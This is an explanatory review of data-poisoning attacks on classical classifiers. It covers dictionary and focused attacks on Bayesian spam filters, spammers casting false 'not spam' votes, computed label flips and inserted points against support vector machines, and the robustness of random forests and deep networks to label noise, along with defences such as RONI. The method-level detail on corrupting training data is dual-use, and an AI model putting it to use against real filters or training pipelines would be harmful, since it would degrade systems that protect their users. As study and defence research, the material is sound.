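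An attacker who wants to block one particular message can use much shorter emails. Nelson and colleagues imagine a company that wants to keep a customer from seeing a rival's bid. The company sends the customer spam containing the rival's name, products and employees, and the bid then goes to the spam folder. The 2010 tests of this "focused" attack were also at 1%. When the attacker guessed half the words in the target message, the filter failed to classify it as ham 94% of the time, mostly labelling it "unsure" instead. When the attacker guessed all the words, the attack always worked, and the filter classified 86% of the targets as spam. Such an attack need not noticeably change overall accuracy, since it raises the scores of only a few words.

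### The dispute over Bayesian poisoning

People in the email business had argued for years about such attacks, which they called "Bayesian poisoning" after the rule of probability behind the word scores. Graham-Cumming (2006), who worked on a Bayesian filter called POPFile, reviewed the evidence in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* for the trade journal *Virus Bulletin*. He observed that opinions seemed to depend on what each side was selling. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, claimed that poisoning worked. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, claimed that it had little effect, as did the programmer Paul Graham, who had made the method popular.

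The two sides were also talking about different attacks. Many people used "poisoning" to mean padding a spam message with innocent words to get it past a filter, which is evasion. Graham-Cumming had tested this against POPFile in 2004 by adding random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He then gave the sender feedback through a "web bug", a remote image that reveals when someone opens a message, and trained a second filter on the results. After 10,000 messages to a single user, he had found a small set of words that would get spam into the inbox. Blocking remote images was enough to stop this attack.

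Henry Stern, Justin Mason and Michael Shepherd of Dalhousie University came closer to the dictionary attack in the same year. They added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter, and measured its precision, the share of messages marked as spam that really are spam. Precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. The test spam also contained the added words, so these figures do not strictly measure performance on clean mail, but Graham-Cumming found in the data that the poisoned filter was biased towards classifying messages as spam.

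Graham-Cumming also tested a new attack intended to let more spam through. He trained a simple Bayesian filter and ran 10,075 of his own emails through it, mixed with junk messages that each contained one random eight-letter word. The filter retrained on every message, using its own classification as the label. Each junk message added to the total number of spam messages without containing any typical spam word, so those words became less frequent in spam and their scores fell. With 341,700 junk messages, 100 for every real spam message, the share of spam the filter caught fell from 99.8% to just under 97%. The junk made up about 97% of all the mail, and the filter became slightly better at recognising legitimate mail. Graham-Cumming concluded that Bayesian poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

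Two years later, the SpamBayes experiments made the attack look far more practical, since 101 long dictionary emails did more harm than hundreds of thousands of one-word messages. This was mainly because the one-word messages diluted the scores of spam words a little at a time, whereas each dictionary email directly raised the spam scores of words used in legitimate mail.

It is less clear whether spammers ever used the attack. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, called the attack very similar to the Dalhousie work and wrote that he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since. He also asked how large the emails had to be, and suggested limiting how many tokens the filter learns from each message. This limit would remove most of the advantage of sending a whole dictionary. In his thesis, Nelson reproduced real emails that looked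 like dictionary or focused attacks. They advertised nothing, and several were full of rare words. They would probably have had the same effect as an attack on a filter that trained on them, but the senders' intentions are unknown.

### False reports that spam is legitimate

An attacker can corrupt the training labels of a filter that learns from its users' reports. Nelson studied a small-scale version of this attack, which he called pseudospam. The attacker sends harmless text, perhaps from a newspaper, under headers typical of the attacker's spam. A user who sees no advertisement may leave the message in the inbox, and the filter then trains on it as legitimate mail. The filter comes to associate those headers with legitimate mail, so later spam with similar headers gets through. By controlling less than 10% of the training data, the attacker got almost 90% of the target spam past the filter.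 The attack depends on users mistaking the messages for legitimate mail, which Nelson considered a weaker assumption than the one behind the dictionary attack.

On large webmail services, where users vote on whether messages are spam, spammers can cast votes themselves. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of voting data from one large provider. Spammers used networks of hijacked computers to control other people's email accounts and had those accounts vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The researchers' method for finding groups of colluding accounts identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. According to the paper, the false votes let spammers' internet addresses keep sending mail for longer before the provider blocks them.

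Spammers also used false labels in campaigns against Gmail's filter in late 2017 and early 2018, according to Bursztein, who worked at Google. His account is good evidence that spammers thought false labels were worth the effort. It does not show that the filter got worse, because he calls the campaigns attempts and gives neither the number of false reports nor Gmail's accuracy before and after.

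Any loss may have been limited. Gmail combined several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so false reports that misled one part would not necessarily have changed the final decision. Bursztein recommends running each new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic before relying on it, and testing it on a fixed, carefully chosen set of attacks and normal content. A company that does both could reject a badly poisoned model before it reached any users. However, he counted only the campaigns that Google noticed.

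### Rejecting messages that lower accuracy

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which tests each message before the filter learns from it. The defender trains one small filter without the message and another with it, then compares their accuracy on separate mail with known labels. If the message causes substantially more errors, the defender leaves it out of the training set.

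In the first trial, the defender trained the small filters on 20 messages and tested them on 50, repeating this five times for each candidate. Adding a dictionary email reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by an average of at least 6.8, while adding an ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between those values rejected every dictionary email and none of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

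Barreno and colleagues later ran a larger trial with training and test sets of 100 messages. They measured how much ordinary messages changed accuracy, and rejected any message whose effect was more than three standard deviations below the median. Every dictionary email fell more than five standard deviations below it, so RONI removed them all. The Usenet attack had cut the share of legitimate email classified correctly to 47%, and with RONI it returned to 95%.

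When there was no attack, RONI rejected 2.8% of ordinary ham and 3.1% of ordinary spam, and the filter's accuracy on ham fell from 97% to 95%. Accuracy on spam rose from 80% to 87%, apparently because some ordinary messages had made the filter less accurate. Overall accuracy on a half-spam mailbox therefore improved slightly, but users usually mind losing a real message more than deleting an extra piece of spam. Training time was a more serious problem, growing about a hundredfold because the defender had to train several extra filters for every message. Barreno and colleagues also warned that RONI might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which can look more like ham than like earlier spam, and so slow the learning that the filter needs most.

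The RONI defence largely failed against focused attacks. When the attacker knew every word of the target message, RONI removed only 25% of the attack emails, and the filter still failed to classify 79% of the targets as ham. A focused attack email targets one future message that probably resembles nothing in the defender's test mail, so it barely affects measured accuracy.

The 2008 paper also tested a defense that leaves the poisoned data in place and changes the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and ham, so higher thresholds might still separate them. When the defender recalculated the thresholds from the training mail, the filter no longer marked any ham as spam. But it classified almost all spam as unsure even at a poisoning rate of 1%, so users had to sort it by hand. Later sanitization methods, including those Steinhardt and colleagues tested on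 Enron mail, look for messages that lie unusually far from the rest of their class, which avoids retraining a filter for each message.

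## Support vector machines: choosing the labels and points that do the most damage

The dictionary attack on SpamBayes needed no calculation, because the filter scores each word separately. In a support vector machine, the effect of one malicious example depends on the rest of the training data, so an attacker who wants to do the most damage has to compute which labels to reverse or which points to add. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) added a single computed image to 100 training images of handwritten digits. In their example runs, the error rate on clean test images rose from 2–5% to 15–20%.

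### Margin, hinge loss and support vectors

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes, with the labels +1 and −1. In its linear form it gives each input x a score

f(x) = w · x + b,

where w holds one number for each feature of the input and b is a constant. The machine predicts the first class if the score is positive and the second if it is negative, so the boundary lies where the score is zero. The strip between the scores −1 and +1 is the margin. Training looks for a boundary with a wide margin and few examples inside the strip or on the wrong side of it.

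The penalty for an example with label y is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y · f(x)). Examples on the correct side and outside the margin cost nothing. If an example has the label +1 and a score of 3, its loss is 0, and reversing the label raises the loss to 4. For an example close to the boundary, with a score of 0.2, the same change raises the loss only from 0.8 to 1.2. Training minimises

½‖w‖² + C · (sum of the hinge losses),

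where a small ‖w‖ means a wide margin and the constant C sets how heavily errors count against it.

In the solution, w is a weighted sum of the training examples, each with a weight α between 0 and C. Examples outside the margin on the correct side have a weight of zero, and the victim could delete them without changing the machine. The others are the support vectors. Those on the edge of the margin have a weight between 0 and C, and those inside it or on the wrong side have the full weight C. *Infinity-norm support vector machines against adversarial label contamination* identifies this reliance on a subset of the examples as a security risk when an attacker can manipulate labels. A confidently classified example has no influence while its label is correct, but mislabelling it can give it a great deal of influence.

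C limits an example's weight but not its feature values. In a linear SVM, an example affects w in proportion to its weight times its feature values, so an attacker who can choose extreme values can still change w a lot.

For curved boundaries, the machine replaces the product of two inputs with a kernel k, a function that measures how similar they are. The score becomes the sum of α · y · k over the support vectors, plus b. The most common non-linear kernel is the radial basis function (RBF), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, so each support vector mainly affects the inputs near it.

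### The attacker's two-level problem

An attacker who inserts examples wants to solve the following problem, in which D_val is a set of clean examples that the victim does not train on:

choose D_m, with at most m examples, to maximise the loss of f on D_val,
where f is the machine that results from training on D_p = D_m || D.

This is a two-level, or bilevel, optimisation problem because it contains the victim's optimisation. To judge a candidate D_m, the attacker must work out how it would affect the trained model. For label flips, the attacker instead chooses at most m examples in D and reverses their labels to produce D_p. The attacker maximises the loss rather than the number of errors because the loss changes gradually as the boundary moves, so the attacker can tell which direction to take.

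Finding the most damaging set of label flips exactly is impractical for all but the smallest training sets. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, point out that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, tried an exhaustive search for the best 20 flips among 300 examples, which has more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations. They stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation. Choosing flips one at a time based on the current SVM does not work well either, because each flip can change the SVM.

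An attacker can adjust inserted points continuously, but finding the most damaging ones is still hard because the loss has many local peaks. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt studied this problem for logistic regression in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026). Logistic regression uses a linear score like the SVM's but minimises cross-entropy. They rewrote the problem to suit a modern global solver and ran four versions of the search on 32 test cases, with an hour for each run. The solver could not prove in any of the 128 runs that it had found the best attack. Even with the better formulation, it could not rule out attacks whose loss was between 4% and 78% higher than that of the best one found.

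*Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) attributes the growing appeal of heuristic attacks to this computational cost. The accuracy losses reported below all come from heuristics, so they are lower limits on what the best attack could do, even when the attacker has full knowledge of the victim's system.

### Choosing which labels to flip

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, showed that an attacker who controls some of the training data can subvert an SVM. Their heuristic generates many candidate sets of label flips and keeps the one that causes the most test errors. It favours examples that an SVM trained on clean data classifies confidently, because these are likely to become support vectors once their labels are flipped. It also coordinates the flips in the two classes to turn the decision boundary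 in the same direction.

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert replaced the random candidates with a systematic search, the adversarial label flips attack (ALFA). They looked for labels that the original machine fits badly but the poisoned machine fits well. If the victim's training produces a machine that fits such labels, its predictions must differ from many of the original ones. The attacker's goal no longer conflicts with the victim's, because both levels of the problem now minimise a loss.

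The attacker searches for labels to flip by alternating between two steps. The first trains an SVM on the labels with the current flips applied. The second keeps that SVM fixed and chooses new flips within the budget, allowing partial flips to keep the calculation easy. The search usually converges after five to ten rounds, and the attacker then reverses the labels with the largest partial flips. On 300 examples, the whole search took about three seconds.

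The search has no poisoned machine to use in the first round, so it picks the examples that the original machine classifies most confidently. Later rounds revise this choice based on how the machine responds.

The researchers compared ALFA with three simpler rules. The first flips labels at random, to imitate ordinary labelling mistakes. "Nearest-first" flips the examples closest to the boundary, as a careless labeller might, and "furthest-first" flips the most obvious examples, as a malicious one might. The tests used ten public datasets, with equal numbers from both classes, 800 test examples and 60 repetitions. The table gives the share of 200 training labels that each method had to flip before the support vector machine reached 50% error, which is no better than guessing.

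| Dataset | Linear, random | Linear, furthest-first | Linear, ALFA | RBF, random | RBF, furthest-first | RBF, ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| satimage (satellite images) | 45.4% | 29.8% | 25.5% | 41.8% | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| a9a (census records) | 43.7% | 27.1% | 29.8% | 31.5% | 18.8% | 12.0% |
| dna (gene sequences) | 42.5% | 45.8% | 44.2% | 40.9% | 31.6% | 17.0% |
| letter (printed letters) | 40.2% | 17.1% | 18.6% | 31.0% | 14.1% | 10.9% |
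| acoustic (vehicle sounds) | 41.5% | 18.8% | 17.3% | 16.3% | 10.2% | 7.1% |
| covtype (forest cover) | 37.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| Mean of all ten datasets | 41.6% | 27.5% | 27.3% | 26.9% | 17.2% | 11.0% |

Against linear machines, choosing which labels to flip took about two thirds as many flips as choosing at random, but ALFA's elaborate search did no better on average than the furthest-first rule, which takes one pass over the data. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert write that ALFA needed fewer flips than the other strategies for both kernels, but their linear results show furthest-first ahead on four of the ten datasets at this size. ALFA did beat furthest-first against the RBF machines, where it needed to flip 11% of the labels on average, compared with 17% for furthest-first.

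Flipping the labels of the examples nearest the decision boundary first was by far the weakest rule, and for linear SVMs it required flipping 71% of the labels on average. This is largely because flipping the label of an example near the boundary barely changes its hinge loss. A careless labeller who gets only these hard cases wrong therefore does little harm.

Flipping the labels of the most obvious examples can also raise the error too far. On some datasets, furthest-first pushed it above 50%, which means the machine had partly learned the classes in reverse and someone could recover useful predictions by reversing its answers. ALFA tended to hold the error at about 50%, because it accounts for how the machine responds to the flipped labels.

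Some of the smallest percentages need careful interpretation. On the forest data, ALFA brought the RBF machine to 50% error with about four flips out of 200, but the plotted error rates for that dataset start at 35% or higher, so the machine was already inaccurate. The training sets were also very small. Averaged over the ten datasets, the share of labels that ALFA had to flip against RBF machines rose from 8% with 100 training examples to nearly 13% with 300. For linear machines, it fell slightly, from about 30% to 26%. Larger training sets therefore gave the RBF machines some protection, but these sets are too small to show how far that trend continues.

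Xiao, Xiao and Eckert attribute the weakness of the RBF machines to the kernel, which spreads examples out in a high-dimensional space. Each example then has few close neighbours to offset its influence, so a single false label can move the boundary a long way.

### Tuned machines and stronger searches

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues repeated the comparison with 500 training examples from each of five datasets (dna, acoustic, ijcnn1, seismic and splice). They chose the kernel width and C, the trade-off between margin and errors, by cross-validation, which repeatedly tests each setting on data left out of training. The 2012 experiments had used a fixed C. They also added new attacks. One lets the labels take values between −1 and +1, adjusts them by following the gradient of the loss, and converts them back into whole flips. Another revises the 2011 heuristic to turn the boundary as far as possible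 from its original angle. The most thorough, called correlated clusters, builds groups of flips that do more harm together and swaps members in and out.

With 20% of the labels flipped, these searches and ALFA brought the error close to 50%, while random, nearest-first and furthest-first flips hardly reached 30%. The correlated clusters often did the most damage, raising the error of RBF machines to almost 50% on the dna and seismic data, but they took much longer to compute. On acoustic and ijcnn1, ALFA and the boundary-turning attack did about as well in much less time. Furthest-first flips again worked fairly well against linear machines and poorly against RBF ones.

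The two kernels behaved similarly under the computed attacks in these experiments. Some of the fragility of the RBF machines in 2012 may therefore have come from their settings or smaller training sets rather than the kernel.

In an artificial example with a curved boundary, the researchers flipped 20 of 200 labels, and the error of an SVM with an RBF kernel rose from 2.5% to 21.75%. This increase of about 19 percentage points is close to learning theory's worst-case limit for fixed answers, which is twice the share of flipped labels, or 20 points here.

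Earlier work had drawn on robust statistics to recommend kernels with bounded values, such as the RBF kernel, because they limit the influence of any example with extreme features. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues point out that such kernels do not help against label flips, since the attacker does not change the features.

### The kernel correction

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov proposed a defence in their 2011 paper that changes the training calculation without removing any examples. To find the weights, an SVM uses a table with one entry for every pair of training examples,

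Q_ij = y_i · y_j · k(x_i, x_j).

The labels affect the table only through the product y_i · y_j, which is +1 if the two labels match and −1 if they differ. The correction assumes that each label was flipped independently with probability μ, and replaces every entry with its expected value. For two different examples, this multiplies the entry by (1 − 2μ)². Diagonal entries stay the same because a label multiplied by itself is always 1.

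With μ = 10%, the correction shrinks all entries off the diagonal to 64% of their size. The new table equals 0.64 times the old one plus 0.36 times its diagonal, which adds a penalty to training that grows with the square of each example's weight. This discourages large weights, so the machine relies on more support vectors and a single false label has less influence. The defender has to guess μ, and a large value also makes the machine less responsive to correctly labelled examples.

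The correction assumes that labels are flipped randomly and independently, whereas an attacker chooses flips that work together. Biggio and colleagues concluded that the correction makes an SVM more robust to manipulated data. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, however, attacked a corrected SVM with ALFA and found that it withstood random flips but "still greatly suffers" from chosen ones. They gave no error rates for this test, so it is unclear how much of the loss in accuracy the correction prevented.

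Other proposals change the loss or the training procedure. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) suggests a bounded loss such as the ramp loss, which stops growing once an example is far enough on the wrong side of the decision boundary. This would limit the penalty from any one malicious example, but training would no longer be a convex problem, so standard methods would not reliably find the best solution. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues suggest treating training as a game in which the defender repeatedly simulates the attack and retrains to account for the likely label flips.

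### Moving an inserted point uphill

An attacker who inserts examples can choose their features as well as their labels. In Biggio, Nelson and Laskov's 2012 attack, the attacker copies an example from one class, gives the copy the other label, and then gradually changes its features to increase the SVM's loss on a validation set.

To find the right direction, the attacker has to know how a small movement of the malicious point would change the trained machine. Retraining once for every pixel would answer this, but slowly. The attack instead uses the optimality conditions that any trained SVM satisfies. Every example on the edge of the margin obeys

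y_i · f(x_i) = 1,

and over the whole training set the sum of α_i · y_i is zero.

Moving the malicious point slightly changes its similarity to the other examples, and therefore their scores. The weights of the examples on the edge and the constant b must then shift so that these equations hold again. For a very small movement, the shifts can be found by solving a system of linear equations, with one equation for each edge example and one for the sum. Examples outside the margin keep a weight of 0, and those inside it or on the wrong side keep a weight of C.

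The attacker now knows how the weights respond and can work out the change in every validation score. Adding up the effects on all validation examples that have a non-zero hinge loss gives the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The attack then repeats four steps:

1. Retrain the machine with the malicious point in its current position.
2. Calculate the gradient of the validation loss.
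3. Move the point a short, fixed distance in that direction.
4. Stop when the validation loss no longer rises by more than a small threshold.

The steps must be short because the equations hold only while no example moves onto or off the edge of the margin. The method also needs a malicious point that affects the machine from the start. Every term of the gradient contains the point's weight α, so if the point moves to where α is zero, the gradient is also zero and the attack stalls. Starting with a copy of an example from deep inside the other class usually avoids this.

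The researchers first tried the method on two clouds of points in a plane, with 25 training examples in each. Against a linear SVM, the attack moved the malicious point to the corner of the permitted region. Without that limit, it would have kept moving the point outward, much as more distant points did more damage to the averaging classifier in the earlier example. With an RBF kernel, a very distant point has almost no similarity to other points and affects few predictions. In that case, the attack ended at the position in the region that gave the highest classification error.

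The gradient method can get stuck on a local peak, and its result depends on which example the attacker copies first. It adds malicious points one at a time rather than optimizing them together. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes how later researchers adapted the two-level approach to neural networks using back-gradient descent.

### One malicious digit among 101

For their main experiment, Biggio and colleagues trained linear support vector machines to tell apart pairs of MNIST digits: 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0. Each machine learned from 100 images, and the attacker used another 500 for validation. Every image has 784 pixels, and the attacker could set each one to any shade between black and white.

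The finished malicious images looked like blurred mixtures of the two digits. The lower stroke of a 7 labelled as a 1 straightened until it resembled a 1. The lower part of a 9 became rounder, like an 8, and a faint ring appeared around a 4 labelled as a 0. Someone checking the labels might take such an image for bad handwriting.

Each run of the attack starts with a single mislabelled copy, so the first step shows the effect of ordinary mislabelling. The computed image did much more harm, raising the error to 15–20%. The poisoning rate was 1 in 101, or about 1%.

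These were favourable cases for the attacker. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* reports that the researchers ran the attack five times from different starting images and kept the best result. An attacker who knows the training data could do the same in private, so this is a fair test of the threat, but it doesn't measure the average effect of one malicious image. In a second experiment, the researchers ran the attack without restarts and averaged the results over many randomly chosen training sets. The error grew steadily with the number of malicious images, and reached 15–20% only when they made up at least 4–6% of the training data. Results varied widely between runs, which the researchers attributed to the small training and validation sets.

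The guarantee for a rule with the fewest disagreements is of little use in this experiment. It covers only the benign training images, and a linear boundary with 784 features can usually fit 101 images whatever their labels. Many boundaries fit the benign images perfectly but classify new images very differently from one another. The malicious image can shift training towards an inaccurate boundary without causing any training errors. With far more images than pixels, the benign images would constrain the boundary more tightly.

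### Larger tests with inserted points

Costa and colleagues tested inserted points more broadly, using logistic regression on eight datasets. They trained on 30% of each dataset, or about 60 to 1,400 examples. The attacker fixed the labels in advance, half for each class, and chose only the features. To find a damaging attack, they used a fast local method with five random starts rather than the global solver. The table shows the average loss of accuracy on clean test data, in percentage points, over five splits of the data. The budgets are shares of the benign set, so 20% corresponds to a poisoning rate of 17%.

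| Dataset | Malicious examples at 5% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase (spam) | 26.0 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| College (type of university) | 14.4 | 18.0 | 18.5 |
| Banknote (counterfeits) | 13.2 | 17.6 | 28.7 |
| OJ (choice of juice brand) | 3.5 | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 2.7 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| fgl (glass fragments) | 1.5 | 12.7 | 17.1 |
| Biopsy (breast cancer) | 1.4 | 3.5 | 9.9 |
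| Smarket (stock market) | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

The same budget lowered the spam classifier's accuracy by 26 points and the cancer classifier's by 1.4. The stock market model's accuracy barely fell, but it was only 51% before the attack, so it had little room to fall. On the spam data, adding more than about 69 malicious examples to the 1,380 benign ones hardly lowered accuracy further. With 10% or more malicious examples, the spam classifier's answers had almost no correlation with the correct ones.

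The attacker's measure, the total loss on the benign training examples, kept rising even where accuracy had stopped falling. On the spam data, it went from about 908 with a 5% budget to 998 with a 20% budget. The extra poison made the classifier more confident in its mistakes or less confident in its correct answers, but changed few predictions.

Costa and colleagues suggest that datasets are more vulnerable when correct predictions have small scores, so that a slight shift of the boundary can reverse them, or when malicious points can combine features in ways that never occur in the clean data. They did not test these explanations. An attacker might also be unable to produce such combinations, because the attack model allows each feature to take any value within its normal range, independently of the others, and some of the resulting "emails" or "banknotes" may be impossible.

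### What the attacker needs to know

All the SVM attacks above assume that the attacker knows the victim's training data, features and learning algorithm. The attacker can therefore train an identical SVM and test the poison on it. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the training data is usually unrealistic, and they present their results as a worst case. They suggest using a substitute model in practice. For example, an attacker could imitate an intrusion detector's training data by recording traffic from the same kind of network.

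The early papers did not test whether poisoning works when the attacker lacks the real training data. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* tested this for evasion. Using a substitute detector trained on 100 PDF files, a fifth as many as the real detector used, attackers got malicious files past the real one only slightly less often than with full knowledge. Poisoning might well be harder than evasion, since the malicious point has to work in combination with training examples the attacker has never seen.

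Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, later tested both kinds of attack on a wide range of linear and non-linear classifiers. They found that success against an unknown target depends mainly on the target's vulnerability and the complexity of the substitute model used to compute the attack. An attacker can therefore sometimes succeed without the exact training data, but the error rates from full-knowledge experiments may not hold for a different model.

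The attacker must also have control over the labels. Label flips are plausible where users supply the labels, as in collaborative spam filtering or with PDFrate, an online malware detector that asks users to check its decisions. An inserted point must also carry the label the attack requires, which Biggio and colleagues regard as an important practical limitation where someone else assigns the labels.

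Finally, the attacker must turn the computed features into a real object. This is easy for the digits, because the features are the pixels. For an email, the attacker has to write a message that the filter's software converts into those features, and Biggio and colleagues left that problem open.

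## Random and single-class label flips in image and sound classifiers

Random flips require none of the knowledge needed for the computed attacks on support vector machines (SVMs), and their effect on accuracy varies greatly by type of model. When Khan and Abusaqer flipped 20% of the training labels on images of handwritten digits, logistic regression lost 7.05 percentage points of accuracy, a linear SVM lost 4.95 and a random forest lost 0.75.

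A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, in this case 100. Each tree classifies an image through a series of yes-or-no tests on its pixels. The table shows accuracy on clean test images.

| Dataset and learner | No flips | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 90.1% | 87.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| Digits, linear SVM | 84.0% | 81.3% | 80.5% | 79.1% |
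| Digits, random forest | 94.8% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 94.0% |
| Clothing, logistic regression | 83.0% | 81.1% | 79.8% | 78.0% |
| Clothing, linear SVM | 76.7% | 71.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Clothing, random forest | 84.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 84.4% |

Each figure comes from a single run with one random seed and 2,000 test images. At 94% accuracy, the choice of test images alone gives a margin of error of about one percentage point either way, so the forest's losses are too small to distinguish from zero. The small rise in the SVM's accuracy on clothing between 10% and 20% flips is probably chance too. But with 20% of labels flipped, logistic regression classified 141 fewer digits correctly and the forest only 15 fewer, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. *A Structured Approach to the Analysis of Remote Sensing Images* (2019) similarly found that, with 1% to 10% of labels flipped, the error of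 a random forest stayed nearly flat while that of logistic regression rose notably.

### Why a random forest can lose less

Logistic regression on these images has 7,850 parameters, a weight for each pixel in each class and a constant for each class, but only 8,000 training images. A false label produces a large loss, which training reduces by changing weights that also affect the scores of other images. In a decision tree, a false label counts as one vote in one leaf, the group of training examples that end up together after the last test.

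Random flips also tend not to change which tests a tree uses, as Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2016), in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise*, proved for two classes and large samples. Many tree-growing programs choose the test that most reduces Gini impurity, which is 2pq for a group with class shares p and q. If each label flips with probability η, the share p becomes (1 − 2η)p + η, and the reduction in impurity from any test shrinks by the factor

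(1 − 2η)².

Suppose a test divides an evenly mixed group into two pure halves. With clean labels, impurity falls from 0.5 to 0. With 20% of labels flipped, each half is labelled 80% one class and 20% the other, so impurity falls only to 0.32. The flips shrink this reduction to 36% of its original size, but they shrink every other test's reduction by the same proportion, so the same test still ranks first.

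Each leaf then takes the label that most of its examples have. If all of a leaf's examples truly belong to one class, it needs 26 of them to keep the right majority with 99% probability when 20% of labels are flipped, and 231 when 40% are. These figures come from a formula that Ghosh and colleagues call loose. A forest helps further because its trees make partly different mistakes, which tend to cancel out when it combines their answers.

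In experiments on a public collection of spam data, randomly flipping 40% of the training labels lowered the accuracy of a forest of decision trees from 91.8% to 88.7%, a single tree from 89.0% to 79.6%, and an SVM from 89.7% to 69.2%. More data did not always prevent the SVM from losing accuracy. On 40,000 artificial points that a straight line could separate, with 90% of them in one class, flipping 20% of the labels lowered its accuracy from 99.9% to 90.0%, which it could have matched by assigning every point to the larger class.

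Random forests often resist random label flips, but not reliably, and they can do worse than SVMs. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, Bhargava and Stamp (2025) trained ten kinds of model to sort malware into seven families. The SVM's accuracy hardly changed until more than 60% of the labels were flipped, while the random forest's fell almost linearly and was the least robust of the ten. Small leaves might explain the forest's result, but Khan and Abusaqer's forest probably had them too, since their software allows single-example leaves by default. Bhargava and Stamp also describe their procedure inconsistently, saying once that they flipped test labels and elsewhere that they flipped training labels.

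### How many random flips leave the truth in the lead

Learners can survive random flips because the false labels disagree with one another. Suppose there are k classes and a share α of the labels is false, spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong classes. Among many similar images, a share 1 − α keeps the true label and each false label gets α / (k − 1). The true label remains the most common as long as

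1 − α > α / (k − 1), which gives α < (k − 1) / k.

When false labels are spread evenly over the wrong classes, the correct label remains the most common one in each class until 50% of labels are false with two classes, or 90% with ten. If 80% of all labels in a set of digits are false, 20% of the sevens are still labelled 7, while each other label appears on only 8.9% of them. At 90%, all ten labels are equally common, so a label gives no information about the image.

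Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved this argument formally in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. Random flips bring the label probabilities closer together but do not change their order. If a learner's estimates of these probabilities become exact as the data grow, its accuracy will therefore approach the best possible at any flip rate below the limit, even when the rate is unknown. Some deep neural networks meet this condition.

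The limit drops to one half if all the mislabelled examples of a class get the same wrong label, because one wrong class then receives every flip. Priebe and colleagues trained image networks on digits and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. With evenly spread flips, accuracy declined slowly until close to 90% of the labels were flipped. When they changed labels only from each class to the next, accuracy did not drop sharply until close to 50%.

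The theorem assumes unlimited data and a learner that in effect pools the labels of similar images. A learner that copied the label of the single most similar training image would be wrong about 20% of the time if 20% of labels were flipped, even on a very easy task. Taking the most common label among the 15 most similar images would give a wrong answer less than once in 200 times, assuming those images all truly belonged to the same class.

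### Memorised labels in deep networks

Deep networks can memorise wrong labels because they have enough parameters to store individual labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave every training image in CIFAR-10 a random label. A network with 1.6 million parameters learned to reproduce all of these labels but classified only 9.8% of test images correctly, about the rate expected from guessing. On ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network reproduced 95% of the random labels. Standard methods against overfitting usually did not prevent this memorisation.

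When Zhang and colleagues randomised part of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every training label, and the test error rose steadily with the share randomised. They drew the new labels from all ten classes, so a tenth were correct by chance. Randomising every label made 90% of them false, which is the limit for ten classes.

More recent networks also lose a lot of accuracy if training continues long enough. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) took two image networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs, or passes through the data. The table gives their accuracy on clean test images, averaged over five runs.

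| Training labels | Share false | ViT-S | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Random flips | 20% | 90.6% | 92.4% |
| Noisiest set of human labels | 40% | 72.1% | 74.8% |
| Random flips | 60% | 48.1% | 52.4% |

The networks' accuracy had roughly halved by the point where 60% of labels were flipped, well below the theoretical limit of 90%. A learner that copied single labels would score about 40% at that flip rate, so the networks did only somewhat better.

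Accuracy fell because the network fitted the false labels, not because it had too few correct ones. Li and colleagues used the trained ViT-S network to find suspect examples in the training set with 60% of the labels flipped, removed 56% of the set, and trained again from the same starting point. Accuracy rose from 48.1% to 94.7%, compared with 49.9% when they removed the same number of examples at random. About 20,000 correct labels were therefore enough for nearly full accuracy once most of the false ones were removed.

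### Training length

Networks tend to learn correct labels before incorrect ones. Many photographs of ships share features, so their correct labels push the network's parameters in a similar direction. A ship labelled as a frog has little in common with real frogs, and the network can fit that label only through details specific to the image. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) describes this order as a common pattern in training on partly corrupted labels.

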